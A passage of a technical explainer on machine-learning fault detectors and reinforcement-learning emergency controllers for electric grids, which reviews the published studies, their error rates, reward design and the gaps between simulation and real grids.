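A spinning generator can push several times its normal current into a short circuit, but the inverter of a solar plant or battery limits its current to protect its electronics. For example, a feeder might normally carry up to 400 amperes and have a relay set to trip above 800. While the main grid supplies the feeder, a short circuit draws 5,000 amperes and the relay trips. If the feeder separates from the grid and runs on batteries whose inverters deliver at most 480 amperes, the same short circuit draws only 480 and the relay doesn't trip. A setting of 450 would detect the fault, but it is only 50 amperes above the highest normal load.

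High-resistance faults, such as a live wire lying on dry ground, cause similar problems on any grid. Enlit World describes a US project, led by the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, that uses machine learning to detect such faults, partly to prevent wildfires.

Then there are changes in the network's layout. Suppose a distance relay measures a current I, and another source feeds an extra current J into the line partway to the fault. If Z₁ is the impedance up to that point and Z₂ the impedance from there to the fault, the relay calculates

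V/I = Z₁ + Z₂(1 + J/I).

When J equals I, the second stretch appears twice as long as it is, and the relay may place a nearby fault outside its zone. Disconnecting the extra source removes the error. Engineers can choose settings for the layouts they expect, but Oelhaf and colleagues note in their 2025 review that settings based on fixed scenarios adapt poorly as grids change.

In all these cases the waveforms may still contain signs of the fault, such as an imbalance between the phases or a burst of high-frequency current. The main attraction of a learned detector is that it can combine many weak signs.

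### From waveform to trip

One detector that the Erlangen group tested uses 48 streams of measurements from a 50-hertz grid. Instruments at each of eight points sample three voltages and three currents 6,400 times a second, or 128 times per cycle.

The detector's input is the latest 20 milliseconds of data, a window of 128 × 48 = 6,144 numbers. Every 2.5 milliseconds, the window moves forward by 16 samples and the detector produces a new output. It uses only samples that have already arrived, as a real relay would have to.

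A program then reduces each window to 304 features. Six come from each stream: its effective value, its highest peak, the ratio between the two, its spread, its largest jump from one sample to the next, and the share of its energy at or above 400 hertz. The other 16 come from the sum of the three phase currents and the sum of the three voltages at each measuring point. These sums stay near zero in a healthy, balanced line and grow when current escapes to earth.

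The features go into a gradient-boosted model with up to 300 small decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the peak current in one stream exceeds some value, and outputs one of at most 31 numbers. During training, each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The model adds the trees' outputs and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1.

A calibration step compares scores with outcomes on separate recordings and converts each score into an estimated fault probability p, because a score of 0.8 doesn't necessarily mean that 80 percent of windows with that score contain a fault. If p reaches a threshold τ, the detector issues a trip. In the simulation, a trip is only a positive output and doesn't operate a breaker.

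A second detector is a convolutional neural network that uses the raw window instead of hand-made features. It passes the window through layers of small filters and learns during training which wave shapes they should respond to.

### Nearly equal scores, very different missed trips

The threshold decides how the detector trades false trips against missed ones. Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2026), in *Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems*, published in November, chose it by a rule that protection engineers could adopt directly:

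minimise MTR(τ), subject to FTR(τ) ≤ 0.001.

The false-trip rate (FTR) is the share of fault-free windows in which the detector trips, and the missed-trip rate (MTR) is the share of windows during a developed fault in which it does not trip. The rule selects the threshold that misses the fewest fault windows while causing a false trip in at most one in a thousand fault-free windows. The tree model's threshold averaged 0.137, so the detector would trip on a window to which the model assigned only a 14 percent probability of containing a fault.

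The test data were 9,022 simulated short circuits published a few months earlier in *PROTECT-90* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2026). The simulated grid operates at 90 kilovolts and has three substations joined by parallel lines. Line length, load, source strength, and the type, location and resistance of the fault vary between simulations. Each recording, or episode, lasts one second and contains one fault, which begins after 0.2 to 0.5 seconds.

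The researchers trained on four fifths of the episodes and tested on the rest, rotating until every episode had been used for testing. They repeated this with three random starting points. They kept all windows from an episode in the same set because neighbouring windows are nearly identical, so training on one would make the next too easy to classify. Within each training set, they held back 15 percent of the episodes for calibration and choosing the threshold.

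Two simpler detectors went through the same procedure. The first, logistic regression, multiplies each of the 304 features by a fixed weight and adds the results. The second, a reference that uses no machine learning, responds to imbalance between the three phase currents.

| Detector | AUC-ROC | Missed windows, developed fault | Missed windows, fault onset | Median delay to first trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
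| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.99999 | 0.007% | 2.1% | 1.3 ms |
| Convolutional network | 0.99970 | 0.008% | 10.8% | 1.5 ms |
| Logistic regression | 0.99931 | 1.99% | 29.3% | 1.8 ms |
| Current imbalance | 0.96966 | 38.3% | 99.97% | 10.2 ms |

Machine-learning studies commonly report AUC-ROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fault window a higher score than a randomly chosen fault-free one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The three learned detectors have almost the same AUC-ROC. The trees and logistic regression differ by only 0.0007, but logistic regression misses about 280 times as many windows of a developed fault.

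AUC-ROC is the area under the curve that plots the share of fault windows caught against the false-trip rate, across all possible thresholds. A relay can only use the part of the curve where the false-trip rate is at most 0.001. That range is 0.001 wide, so it contributes at most 0.001 to the total area. A detector could miss every fault in that range, catch every fault at higher false-trip rates, and still score 0.999.

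The factor of 280 is a rough estimate. The trees missed so few trips that their missed-trip rate varied between test runs by more than its average. But logistic regression missed 1.99 percent with a spread of only 0.55 percentage points, so the gap is real, though its exact size is uncertain.

A detector that misses a fault in one window can still detect it when it decides again 2.5 milliseconds later. The trees and the neural network tripped within 40 milliseconds on every fault that lasted at least one window, while logistic regression failed to do so in 0.23 percent of cases. After a first trip signal, logistic regression also stopped signalling during the fault in 11 percent of episodes, compared with less than half a percent for the trees and the network. These interruptions matter if a relay waits for a signal to persist before it opens the breaker.

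Missed windows at onset are more excusable, because the first window that reaches into the fault contains less than 2.5 milliseconds of it and more than 17.5 milliseconds of normal operation. The trees' median delay of 1.3 milliseconds is about half the interval between decisions, as expected from a detector that nearly always trips on that first window. A conventional relay usually needs one or two cycles, but this comparison favors the trees because their delay excludes filtering, computing time and the time needed to gather measurements from eight places.

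These results also do not show that learned detectors beat conventional protection. The imbalance detector has almost nothing to measure when a fault affects all three phases equally, and it missed 98.6 percent of the windows in such faults. The researchers included it as a deliberately limited reference and did not test a distance or differential relay, the kinds that protect real lines at this voltage.

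### Why false trips cluster after a fault

At the chosen threshold, the trees tripped falsely in 0.006 percent of windows well before a fault, 0.011 percent of those shortly before one, and 0.138 percent of those after the fault had ended. The other detectors showed the same pattern. Currents and voltages oscillate for a while after a fault ends, and several of the trees' features measure sudden jumps and high-frequency energy. The researchers had excluded the first 20 milliseconds after the fault, so the detectors were reacting to what remained of the disturbance.

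A false trip is especially undesirable at that moment, because the grid may have just lost a line. It is unclear how well the simulation represents the moment, because in the dataset the fault vanishes and the line stays connected. On a real grid, breakers would open at both ends of the line and cause another disturbance.

A rate of 0.138 percent sounds small, but the detector makes many decisions after each fault. The study's window counts and the average starting time of the faults imply about 163 of them per episode, spread over 0.4 seconds. If the windows were independent, the same formula as for hidden failures in relays would give the chance of at least one false trip:

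1 − (1 − 0.00138)¹⁶³ ≈ 0.20.

The detector would then issue a false trip after one fault in five. In the tests, it did so after about one in nine (11.3 percent).

| Detector | False trips per window after a fault | Episodes with at least one, if windows were independent | Episodes with at least one, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.138% | 20% | 11.3% |
| Convolutional network | 0.122% | 18% | 12.7% |
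| Logistic regression | 0.164% | 23% | 16.8% |
| Current imbalance | 0.161% | 23% | 19.1% |

Errors in different windows are not independent, because neighbouring windows share 112 of their 128 samples. An oscillation that causes a false trip in one window often causes another in the next. Some faults also leave a stronger disturbance, which concentrates the errors in fewer episodes. The average is 163 × 0.00138 = 0.22 false trips per episode whether or not the errors are independent. If all the false trips fall in 11.3 percent of the episodes, those episodes average about two each.

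The independence formula therefore overstates the risk here by a factor of nearly two, while treating 0.138 percent as the risk per fault would understate it by a factor of about 80. If 1,000 faults each led to one correct trip, and 113 false trips in total followed, about 10 percent of all operations would be wrong, compared with nearly 6 percent for conventional protection in the MRO region. The two figures measure somewhat different things, but the learned detector has no obvious advantage.

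With a stricter limit of one false trip in 10,000 fault-free windows, the trees issued a false trip after only 1.6 percent of faults, but their missed-trip rate rose from 0.007 to 0.195 percent. The neural network's missed-trip rate at that limit was only 0.039 percent. Its AUC-ROC is lower than the trees', so an engineer who chose by AUC-ROC would have picked the wrong detector for this setting.

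Another remedy is to require several positive windows in a row. Requiring four would add 7.5 milliseconds of delay and should remove many of the short bursts. Oelhaf and colleagues mention such rules but did not test them, so their results don't show how many longer bursts would remain.

By contrast, the trees' errors before a fault were confined to about one episode in 9,000, and the window error rates imply that such an episode contained dozens. The model may have classified an unusual but steady operating state as a fault. On a real grid, a state like that could last for hours, and a rule that requires four windows in a row to indicate a fault would not filter out these errors.

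### What the simulated faults leave out

The dataset contains faults but no other events, such as transformers being energised or lines and capacitors being switched. When an operator connects a large transformer, its iron core can saturate, and the transformer then draws a lopsided current of several times the normal value, which fades over many cycles. Conventional relays have logic to recognise this pattern. A detector that looks for jumps and high frequencies could easily misclassify it as a short circuit. The false-trip rates above don't measure this risk because they cover only a quiet grid and the moments after a fault.

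The test also supports the three reasons for wanting learned detectors to different degrees, and it supports the one about layout most strongly. The simulations switched two lines and one external source in and out, making eight combinations, and the trees' missed-trip rate stayed between 0.001 and 0.017 percent in all of them. However, all eight combinations also occurred in the training data.

The evidence is more limited for low fault currents. The dataset represents a grid with many inverters by using weak external sources, but it contains no inverters, whose fault currents differ in shape as well as size. Logistic regression missed 4.7 percent of windows for the faults with the lowest current and 1.1 percent for those with the highest. The neural network showed a similar trend at a much lower level, and the trees showed no such trend.

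High-resistance faults are essentially untested, since the dataset includes no resistance above 10 ohms. Even within that range, all three learned detectors missed the most windows in the quarter of faults with the highest resistance. If a wire on this 90-kilovolt grid fell on soil with a resistance of 500 ohms, the fault would draw at most 104 amperes, because the voltage between one phase and earth is about 52,000 volts. That current is below 283 amperes, the lowest phase current that the researchers measured during any eligible fault.

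The simulation also uses perfect, synchronised measurements from eight places. The detector produces a single probability for the whole network, so it can report that a fault exists but not which line to disconnect. It would need a further stage before anyone could connect it to a breaker. The researchers write that their results do not establish readiness for deployment.

### A detector trained at one relay and used at another

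A utility with thousands of relays would like to train one model and copy it to the rest. In *Characterizing Cross-Relay Generalization Failure in Machine Learning-Based Power System Protection* (October 2026), Nadayil Kizhakkethil, Oelhaf and colleagues tested this approach on a simulated 110-kilovolt grid with eight relays. They trained a model at each relay, using only the voltages and currents measured there, and tested it at all eight. They repeated the training from five random starting points, which gave five results for each of the 64 pairs of training and test locations.

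The model was a simple neural network with two hidden layers. Its task was to detect a fault anywhere on the grid, so it is not a selective line relay, and its error rates do not apply to such relays.

The average F1 score hardly changed. It was 0.730 when a model stayed at its own relay and 0.734 when it moved. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are real, with recall, the share of faults that the detector catches:

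F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of correct alarms, FP the number of false ones and FN the number of missed faults. Meanwhile the false-positive rate rose from 0.088 to 0.341. A moved model raised an alarm in a third of the windows that contained no fault.

About 68 of every 100 windows in the data contain a fault. At its own relay, a model catches 41 of them, misses 27 and raises 3 false alarms. At another relay, it catches 46, misses 22 and raises 11 false alarms. F1 stays near 0.73 because the five extra correct alarms offset the eight extra false ones. F1 also does not count correct decisions to do nothing, which make up nearly all of a relay's decisions in service.

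The errors depended strongly on where the models were trained and tested. Models applied to a different relay at the same substation, or trained at one outer substation and applied at the other, had false-positive rates of around 0.1, close to their rates on the relays they were trained on. When models trained at the middle substation were applied at an outer one, the rate averaged 0.67. The rate for the worst pair of training and test relays in each run averaged 0.91.

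To see whether engineers could predict when moving a model to another relay will fail, the researchers compared how each network internally represented data from the different relays. They expected larger differences to go with more errors, but larger differences were weakly associated with fewer false positives. A utility would therefore have to test the model at every location, at least until someone finds a better predictor.

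These numbers shouldn't be applied to other models. The network received raw, unscaled measurements and missed 40 percent of fault windows even at its own relay. Nadayil Kizhakkethil and colleagues chose it as a controlled baseline and warn against generalising from the size of the effect. Conventional relays also need individual settings, but an engineer can calculate those from the line's impedance.

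Better-prepared models perform better on unfamiliar grids. In *EvEMTBench*, Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on randomly generated grids at one voltage and tested them on four standard grids not used in training. They scaled each window of measurements separately to remove differences in overall current and voltage levels. In most cases, the networks' balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of fault and fault-free windows classified correctly) was between 0.87 and 0.98, compared with 0.5 for guessing. But with measurements from only one end of the line, networks trained at 345 kilovolts scored about 0.5 on every lower-voltage grid.

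Further training on the target grid raised the results to between 0.95 and 0.99, but training only on that grid reached the same range in most comparisons. If a utility has to simulate its own grid anyway, it therefore gains little from starting with a model trained elsewhere.

### When conditions change on the same grid

The benchmark also tests models on the same grid under operating conditions and faults that differ from those in training. Some neural networks achieved balanced accuracy near 0.99. The random forest, another model built from decision trees, fell to about 0.5 in several tests because it classified almost every window as a fault.

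A simple overcurrent threshold did better than the learned model in two of these cases. It scored 0.916 against 0.499 on the grid with parallel lines, and 0.914 against 0.886 on a 39-node grid. The researchers caution that this does not prove the threshold superior in general. The learned models scored about 0.98 and 0.99 on the other two grids.

For each test, the researchers picked one learned model by its results on held-back data from the same kind of conditions as the training data, much as a careful buyer at a utility would. They picked the random forest in 8 of 12 fault-detection tests, including those in which it later failed badly. The results on held-back data did not reveal the problem.

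Even in familiar conditions, the chosen detectors missed 19 to 26 percent of fault windows on two of the four grids. The fault-detection task in this benchmark again excludes harmless switching. A separate task includes it and requires the models to sort windows into as many as 23 kinds of event. Their balanced accuracy on that task was between 0.64 and 0.78, though mistaking one kind of fault for another also lowers this score.

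### Fault type is easier than fault location

A selective relay has to know roughly where a fault is. *Controlled Comparison of Machine Learning Models for Fault Classification and Localization* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen kinds of model for identifying the type and location of faults, using the PROTECT-90 simulations and data windows of 10 to 50 milliseconds. A neural network identified the type of fault, such as one phase to earth or two phases together, with an F1 score of 0.989 from 10 milliseconds of data. Gradient-boosted trees scored 0.98 with 50 milliseconds but only 0.42 with 10.

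Locating faults was much harder. The best models had an average error of about 10 percent of the line's length, and longer windows barely helped. The researchers suspect that parallel lines and sources partway along the line make different faults look alike, regardless of window length. An error of 10 percent would use up half the margin that engineers leave in a distance relay's Zone 1, and individual errors can be much larger.

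The accurate models made decisions quickly enough for protection. On one core of a laptop processor, the neural network took about 0.6 milliseconds per decision, and the slowest accurate model took about 3 milliseconds. One method that compares each window with stored examples took more than a second, which is too slow.

The wider literature is hard to judge because many studies omit important measurements. Of the 119 studies that Oelhaf and colleagues reviewed, 23.5 percent gave no measure of performance beyond general statements of accuracy. Accuracy can mislead when faults are rare. If one window in 1,000 contains a fault, a detector that never trips is 99.9 percent accurate. About a quarter of the studies assumed a communication link, but few examined its delays or failures. Of 19 studies on locating faults in transmission grids, only one connected physical equipment to the simulation.

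### Real recordings, laboratories and live feeders

Some researchers have moved beyond simulation, usually by running a detector on stored recordings. *Fault Inception Detection in Real-World Disturbance Data for Power System Protection* (Oelhaf, Pashaei and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such test, which used 12,053 disturbances from the French 90-kilovolt grid. The detector worked offline and could not open a breaker. It used hand-written rules, so its results don't directly measure how learned models perform, but they show how much harder real disturbances can be than simulated ones. The recordings came without labels, and the researchers checked 300 by eye. In those, the detector found 96.6 percent of the faults, but about one in five of its detections was wrong. Most of the errors were switching operations and other brief disturbances that resembled faults, which the simulations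 had left out. The 300 recordings were not a purely random sample, so the rates may differ for the whole archive.

Learned models have had smaller trials of this kind. The 2025 review includes a neural network tested on fewer than 200 real events from the Finnish grid. *Testing Machine Learned Fault Detection and Classification on a DC Microgrid* (2022) describes a harder test, in which five models trained on simulated faults were given data from real faults on a small direct-current grid at Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico. Three of the five could detect the fault. These models also ran on collected data and did not control the base's breakers.

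In *Training system for AI assisted micro-PMU gradient protection*, Bencsik, Conka and colleagues tested a neural network on real hardware in a laboratory. They put the network, which had only eight hidden neurons, into a measuring device and fed it simulated signals through a converter. The network responded to a fault in 60 to 90 microseconds, while two commercial relays in the same laboratory took 21 and 25 milliseconds to trip. The relays use about one cycle of data, which makes them slower but less sensitive to a brief spike. The prototype had no breaker, and the team observed its output on an analyser.

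In *Hardware in loop validation of a machine learning algorithm* (2026), a learned model came closer to real control by sending its decisions over a standard substation network to a physical relay. The relay protected one end of a simulated three-ended line with an inverter-based plant, so a wrong decision could not have disconnected anyone. *End-to-End Microgrid Protection Using Distributed Data-Driven Methods* proposes going further, with a design in which learned models at neighbouring relays locate a fault together and control the breakers themselves.

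None of these tests let a learned detector control a breaker on a public grid. The Erlangen group's project page, FAU's *Coordinated power system protection using machine learning*, still lists real-time laboratory validation among its objectives. The project runs until June 2027.

Idaho National Laboratory's *SI-Assisted Fault Detection* is more optimistic and rates the technology at 7 on a readiness scale of 9, which normally means a prototype has worked in realistic surroundings. But the rating also covers models that spot deteriorating equipment before it fails. A false alarm from one of those leads to an unnecessary inspection, which is less serious than a false trip that can take a line out of service.

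## Learned controllers that shed load, open lines or split the grid

In a wider emergency, a controller may have to choose among several disconnections that might each stop a cascade but would leave different customers without power, whereas a fault detector only has to decide whether a fault exists. A conventional remedial action scheme leaves little of this choice open, because engineers work out the response to each event beforehand. They are trying machine learning mainly because there are now far too many cases to work out this way.

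### A remedial action scheme and its table

In the earlier example of a city supplied by three identical lines, each with a limit of 400 megawatts, N-1 capped the transfer at 800 megawatts. A remedial action scheme can raise the cap to 1,000 megawatts by disconnecting some customers as soon as a line opens.

The triggering event is the opening of a breaker on one of the lines. The arming condition is a flow above 400 megawatts, because a single line can carry anything less. When a line opens while the scheme is armed, the controller looks up the flow just before the event and the number of lines lost. It then trips breakers that feed enough customers to match the entry in a table:

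| Flow before the event | Load to shed if one line opens | Load to shed if two lines open |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 400 MW | 0 | 0 |
| 400–600 MW | 0 | 200 MW |
| 600–800 MW | 0 | 400 MW |
| 800–1,000 MW | 200 MW | 600 MW |

Engineers set the amount of load to shed in each row for the highest flow that row covers. If one line opens at a flow of 820 megawatts, shedding 20 megawatts would be enough, but the scheme sheds 200. Rows covering narrower ranges would reduce unnecessary shedding, but engineers would have to study more cases and get them approved.

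This table has eight entries because only the flow and the number of lost lines matter. Suppose that on a larger grid the right response depends on ten quantities, such as the output of several wind farms and the load in several districts, and that engineers divide each into four ranges. That gives 4¹⁰ combinations, or about a million. The 39-node test grid that many researchers use has 46 lines, and there are 1,082 ways for at most two of them to be out of service. A full table would need more than a billion entries for each triggering event, and filling them in would take about 36 years at one simulation per second.

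In practice, engineers study only the worst case or a few typical ones. *Adaptive Power System Emergency Control using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Huang et al., 2019) describes how operators compare the current situation with the conditions in lookup tables and pick the nearest match. The 2011 blackout in the south-western United States unfolded over 11 minutes, too quickly for operators to understand the causes and respond effectively.

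A formula, such as the polynomial used to set the arming levels at the Jim Bridger plant, can replace much of a table and cover flows that planners never simulated. A neural network can handle more inputs and more complicated relationships, but engineers find it much harder to interpret.

### Training a controller by trial and error

Huang and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States, used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and gets a score, called the reward, after each one. Training gradually changes the program's decision rule so that it collects more reward.

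They applied it to slow voltage recovery after a short circuit, a problem that grows as air conditioning spreads. The short circuit briefly lowers the voltage, and air-conditioner motors stall. The stalled motors draw a large current, which can hold the voltage down for several seconds after the fault has ended. Undervoltage relays then disconnect customers in steps, but each relay uses only the voltage at its own substation.

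On a simulated 39-node grid, the learning problem had these parts:

- The state consists of 11 measurements, mostly voltages, together with the share of load still connected at three substations. The network's input includes the last ten readings of each, or 110 numbers.
- The action is to shed another 20 percent of the original load, or nothing, at each of the three substations. This gives 2³ = 8 possible actions every 0.1 seconds.
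- The constraint is a recovery standard. Voltage must return to 80 percent of normal within 0.33 seconds after the fault clears, 90 percent within 0.5 seconds and 95 percent within 1.5 seconds.
- The reward penalises both low voltage and disconnected load.

The network estimates Q(s, a), the total reward that will follow if the controller takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. After each simulated step, training moves the estimate towards

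r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward for the step, s′ the new state and γ a factor of at most 1 that discounts later rewards. After training, the controller always takes the action with the highest Q.

### How the weights decide who loses power

The reward for each step is

r = 260 ΣΔV − 150 ΣΔP − 3u.

ΔV is how far a substation's voltage falls below the standard, written as a negative number, or zero if it doesn't fall short. ΔP is the load that the controller disconnects in that step, and u penalises an order to shed load where none is left. If any voltage is still below 95 percent four seconds after the fault clears, the reward is −1,000 instead.

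Suppose the controller must disconnect either 40 megawatts in the eastern district, where the motors have stalled, or 15 megawatts in the western district. Either action fully restores the voltage after another half second (five steps). Voltages are given as fractions of the normal voltage, and one unit of load is 100 megawatts.

| | Disconnect 40 MW in the east | Disconnect 15 MW in the west |
|---|---|---|
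| Average voltage shortfall, east | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Average voltage shortfall, west | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Voltage penalty | 260 × 0.03 × 5 = 39 | 260 × 0.06 × 5 = 78 |
| Load penalty | 150 × 0.40 = 60 | 150 × 0.15 = 22.5 |
| Total reward | −99 | −100.5 |

The east loses power by a margin of 1.5 points. On the same grid, raising the weight on load from 150 to 200 would change the totals to −119 and −108, and the west would lose power instead. The choice switches at a weight of 156.

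The reward also treats a megawatt at a hospital the same as a megawatt at a warehouse. Engineers could weight each substation separately, but somebody would have to choose those weights too. Huang and colleagues chose the weights in their reward by simulating random actions to find a rough range, training controllers with several combinations and keeping the one that performed best. That is a reasonable way to get training to work, but it doesn't measure how much a blackout harms the people in each district.

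### Tests against relays and an optimiser

Training took 1.2 million steps and 21 hours. The researchers then tested the controller in 960 scenarios with new fault locations, fault durations and load levels. In 462 of them, the voltage would have recovered too slowly without load shedding.

The learned controller earned a higher reward than conventional undervoltage relays in 92 percent of those 462 scenarios. In one difficult case, it shed about 135 megawatts less than the relays at two substations and met the recovery standard, while the relays had still not restored the voltage three seconds after the fault.

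The second comparison was with an optimiser that uses a model of the grid to predict the effect of each action. The learned controller did better in 57 percent of scenarios when that model was accurate, and in 91 percent when two air-conditioner parameters were 10 percent off. The learned controller took an average of 0.13 seconds to compute, and the optimiser took 23.7 seconds. The simulated event lasted 8 seconds, so the optimiser would have finished too late.

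The learned controller outperformed uncoordinated relays, but much of its advantage may come from coordination, because it combines measurements from several substations while the relays act separately. The optimiser also coordinates, and it was nearly as good when it had an accurate model. The comparison uses the reward that the learned controller was trained to maximise, which favours that controller. It also excludes the 498 scenarios in which the right action was to shed nothing, so it doesn't measure how often the controller would disconnect customers needlessly.

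Zhang, Yue and Wang (2021) also found that learned load shedding was faster and more effective than a conventional relay in their case studies (*Adaptive Load Shedding for Grid Emergency Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning*). PNNL later worked with larger grid models, first a synthetic 2,000-node model of Texas and then a 20,000-node model of a real system.

### Opening a line to relieve the others

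Operators can sometimes relieve an overload by opening a line, without disconnecting any customers. Suppose 300 megawatts flow between two substations over two routes. The first has half the impedance of the second, so it carries 200 megawatts and the second carries 100. If the first route can carry only 180, it overheats. Opening it sends all 300 over the second route, which is safe if that route can carry 350. But if the second route then fails, the substations are separated.

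The Learning to Run a Power Network contests, held from 2019 to 2023, made this kind of switching a popular test for reinforcement learning. Contestants wrote programs to keep a simulated grid running as load and generation changed. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, report that programs using expert rules or brute-force search instead of reinforcement learning took several top-three places.

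Zetto and colleagues also compared controllers on the 14-substation grid from the first contest. A full run has 8,064 steps, or four weeks at the simulator's usual five minutes per step.

| Controller | Average share of the run survived |
|---|---|
| No action | 10.5% |
| Q-learning network | 1.1% |
| Policy network that adjusts generators | 20.7% |
| Policy network that switches connections | 40.3% |
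| Tuned policy network with hand-written rules | 91.8% |
| Network with look-ahead search, original reward | 92.8% |
| Network with look-ahead search, survival reward | 98.4% |

The Q-learning network, the same basic type that PNNL used for load shedding, did much worse than doing nothing. The best controllers simulate sequences of future actions before choosing one, and intervene only when a line is close to its limit.

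An average survival of 98.4 percent is far below what a real grid requires. The average run ended 127 steps early. If the failed runs collapsed halfway through on average, about 3 percent of runs failed, which is equivalent to one collapse every two and a half years. The contest grid is under unusual strain, so this rate isn't a forecast for a real grid, but an average survival time can make rare collapses look unimportant. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation* (2026) adds that contest controllers mainly try to prevent overheating and aren't assessed for stability, so a grid that passes the contest could still be unstable.

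*Adaptive Line Switching for Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems* (Sami, Biswas and Naeini, 2026) tested switching after a cascade had started. Each simulated cascade began with the random loss of two lines. After every further outage, a controller could open one more line or do nothing. The researchers trained it on 400 cascades and tested it on 100 others. The best version used a graph neural network, which combines information from neighbouring lines.

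Compared with no intervention, it reduced the average load loss by 27.8 percent on a 39-node grid, 24.5 percent on a 57-node grid and 4.8 percent on a 118-node grid. On the smallest grid, the worst of the 100 cascades lost 3,776 megawatts of load instead of 5,019. Opening random lines increased the average loss on the two smaller grids, and so did a simple rule that opened the line with the least effect on the others. That rule is a weak baseline because it keeps opening lines even when doing nothing would be better. The small gain on the largest grid is more worrying, since real grids have thousands of nodes.

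### Splitting the grid

Controlled islanding requires a larger decision, because the controller has to choose whether and when to split the grid and which lines to open. Generators that are swinging together should stay together, and each island needs roughly as much generation as load. There are 2³⁸, or about 275 billion, ways to divide 39 nodes into two groups, although most would leave parts of an island unconnected.

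Suppose a boundary leaves an island with 900 megawatts of generation and 1,000 of load, so the island has to shed about 100 megawatts of load to stay running. If moving the boundary by one substation adds 60 megawatts of generation and 20 of load, the shortage falls to 60. A learned controller could compare boundaries like these quickly, or predict from the first swings whether the grid will fall out of step.

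A false split is much more damaging than most false trips. If 500 megawatts were flowing across the boundary, the split leaves one island with a 500-megawatt surplus and the other with an equal shortfall. Splitting too late can be just as bad, because the generators may already have tripped.

PNNL built controlled islanding into its grid simulator alongside load shedding and checked that it worked as designed. Researchers can use the simulator to train an islanding controller, but PNNL's check does not measure how well a learned controller would make islanding decisions. *Physics-informed Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Adaptive Generator Out-of-step Protection* addresses the narrower problem of protecting a generator that is losing synchronism with the grid, and tests its method on a 300-node grid.

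### When the simulator is wrong

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator always differs from the real grid. Some of the differences are large. In their training, each short circuit disappears by itself and every line stays in service, whereas real relays would usually open the faulted line. Sami and colleagues use a simplified calculation that ignores voltage and reactive power. A controller trained that way could not learn to prevent an overvoltage cascade like the one in Spain, because the simulator can't produce one.

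Training can add a second source of error. Detailed simulations are slow, so *Efficient Learning of Voltage Control Strategies via Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hossain, Yin and colleagues, 2022) trains a neural network to imitate the simulator, then trains the controller on that imitation. Each predicted voltage becomes an input to the next prediction, so errors can build up. If every step added an error of 0.1 percent in the same direction, the voltage would be off by 8 percent after 80 steps, while the recovery standard allows a margin of only 5 percent below normal.

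The researchers trained the imitation simulator to predict five steps in a row and regularly retrained it on new data from the full simulator. They also made the large penalty at 95 percent voltage more gradual, because a tiny prediction error could otherwise trigger it. On a 300-node grid, the resulting controller's average reward was 0.8 percent worse than that of a controller trained on the full simulator. Training took about 800 seconds instead of 6,500.

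This shows that engineers can control the second layer of error, but it does not address the first, because the full simulator was also used to evaluate the results. The test also favoured the controller by including the exact location, start and duration of the fault in its inputs. On a real grid, that information would have to come from another device, which could be wrong.

Better load estimates can also help. *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty* (2026) combined noisy readings with a model to correct estimates of the load. The simulated grid survived substantially longer with the corrected estimates and the same control rule.

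### Events missing from training

At 80 steps per event, PNNL's 1.2 million training steps amount to about 15,000 events. If emergencies were as rare in training as on a real grid, one that makes up one event in 10,000 would appear once or twice. Researchers therefore make emergencies much more common in training. About two thirds of PNNL's training runs contained a short circuit. The added emergencies teach the controller more about how to respond to them, but may also make it too quick to shed load when the measurements are ambiguous.

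Engineers can also place a safety filter between the controller and the breakers. The filter in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) simulated each proposed action one step ahead. If the action would load any line above 98 percent of its limit, the filter blocked it and the controller did nothing.

After forced line outages on the 14-substation grid, an unfiltered controller kept the grid running for an average of 50 out of 200 steps. Adding the filter raised this to 158, and a two-level controller with the filter lasted all 200. With the filter alone, however, the peak line load was 114 percent of the limit. A filter that can only block actions can't prevent overloads that happen when the controller does nothing.

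On a larger grid, the unfiltered controller already survived all 200 steps, so the filter could not improve survival. The results are also preliminary. Each stress-test value is an average over only about 20 runs, and the published text still contains a drafting note about replacing its figures.

PNNL tried a different remedy, a hybrid that switches between the learned controller and conventional rules depending on grid conditions. It met the project's targets on the 2,000-node grid in tests with 110 operating cases, including 20 extreme faults. PNNL's *High Performance Adaptive Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-based Real-time Emergency Control (HADREC)* (2023), the project's final report, doesn't give error rates with and without the switch, so it is unclear how much switching helps.

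### Rewards that favour the wrong disconnection

PNNL's reward strongly favours shedding when there is any serious doubt. Disconnecting 100 megawatts costs 150 points. Leaving the voltage too low costs 1,000 points per step after the four-second deadline, or 10,000 per second. If shedding would certainly prevent one second of that penalty, it earns more on average whenever

p × 10,000 > 150,

where p is the probability that the voltage would otherwise stay low. The controller should then shed load even if the risk is only 2 percent. That may be the right choice when the alternative is a regional blackout, but engineers should make it deliberately.

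Line-switching rewards differ even more. The reward in *Real-Time Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems Using Influence Graph* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2025) subtracts nearly one point for each line that fails and at most one point for lost load in each wave of outages. Saving one line is therefore worth more than keeping 90 percent of customers connected. In the reward used by Sami and colleagues, one line failure on the 39-node grid carries the same penalty as losing 2.2 percent of the load. As printed, their formula gives the load term the wrong sign, so it rewards disconnecting customers. This is probably a misprint, since their trained controllers reduced load loss, but the same error in code would be serious.

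Zhou and colleagues include an explicit option to do nothing and a small penalty for every intervention, which discourages unnecessary switching. A simpler reward can also help. In the contest experiments by Zetto and colleagues, a controller rewarded only for keeping the grid running lasted an average of 7,937 steps, compared with 4,484 for the same method with a reward that combined several objectives.

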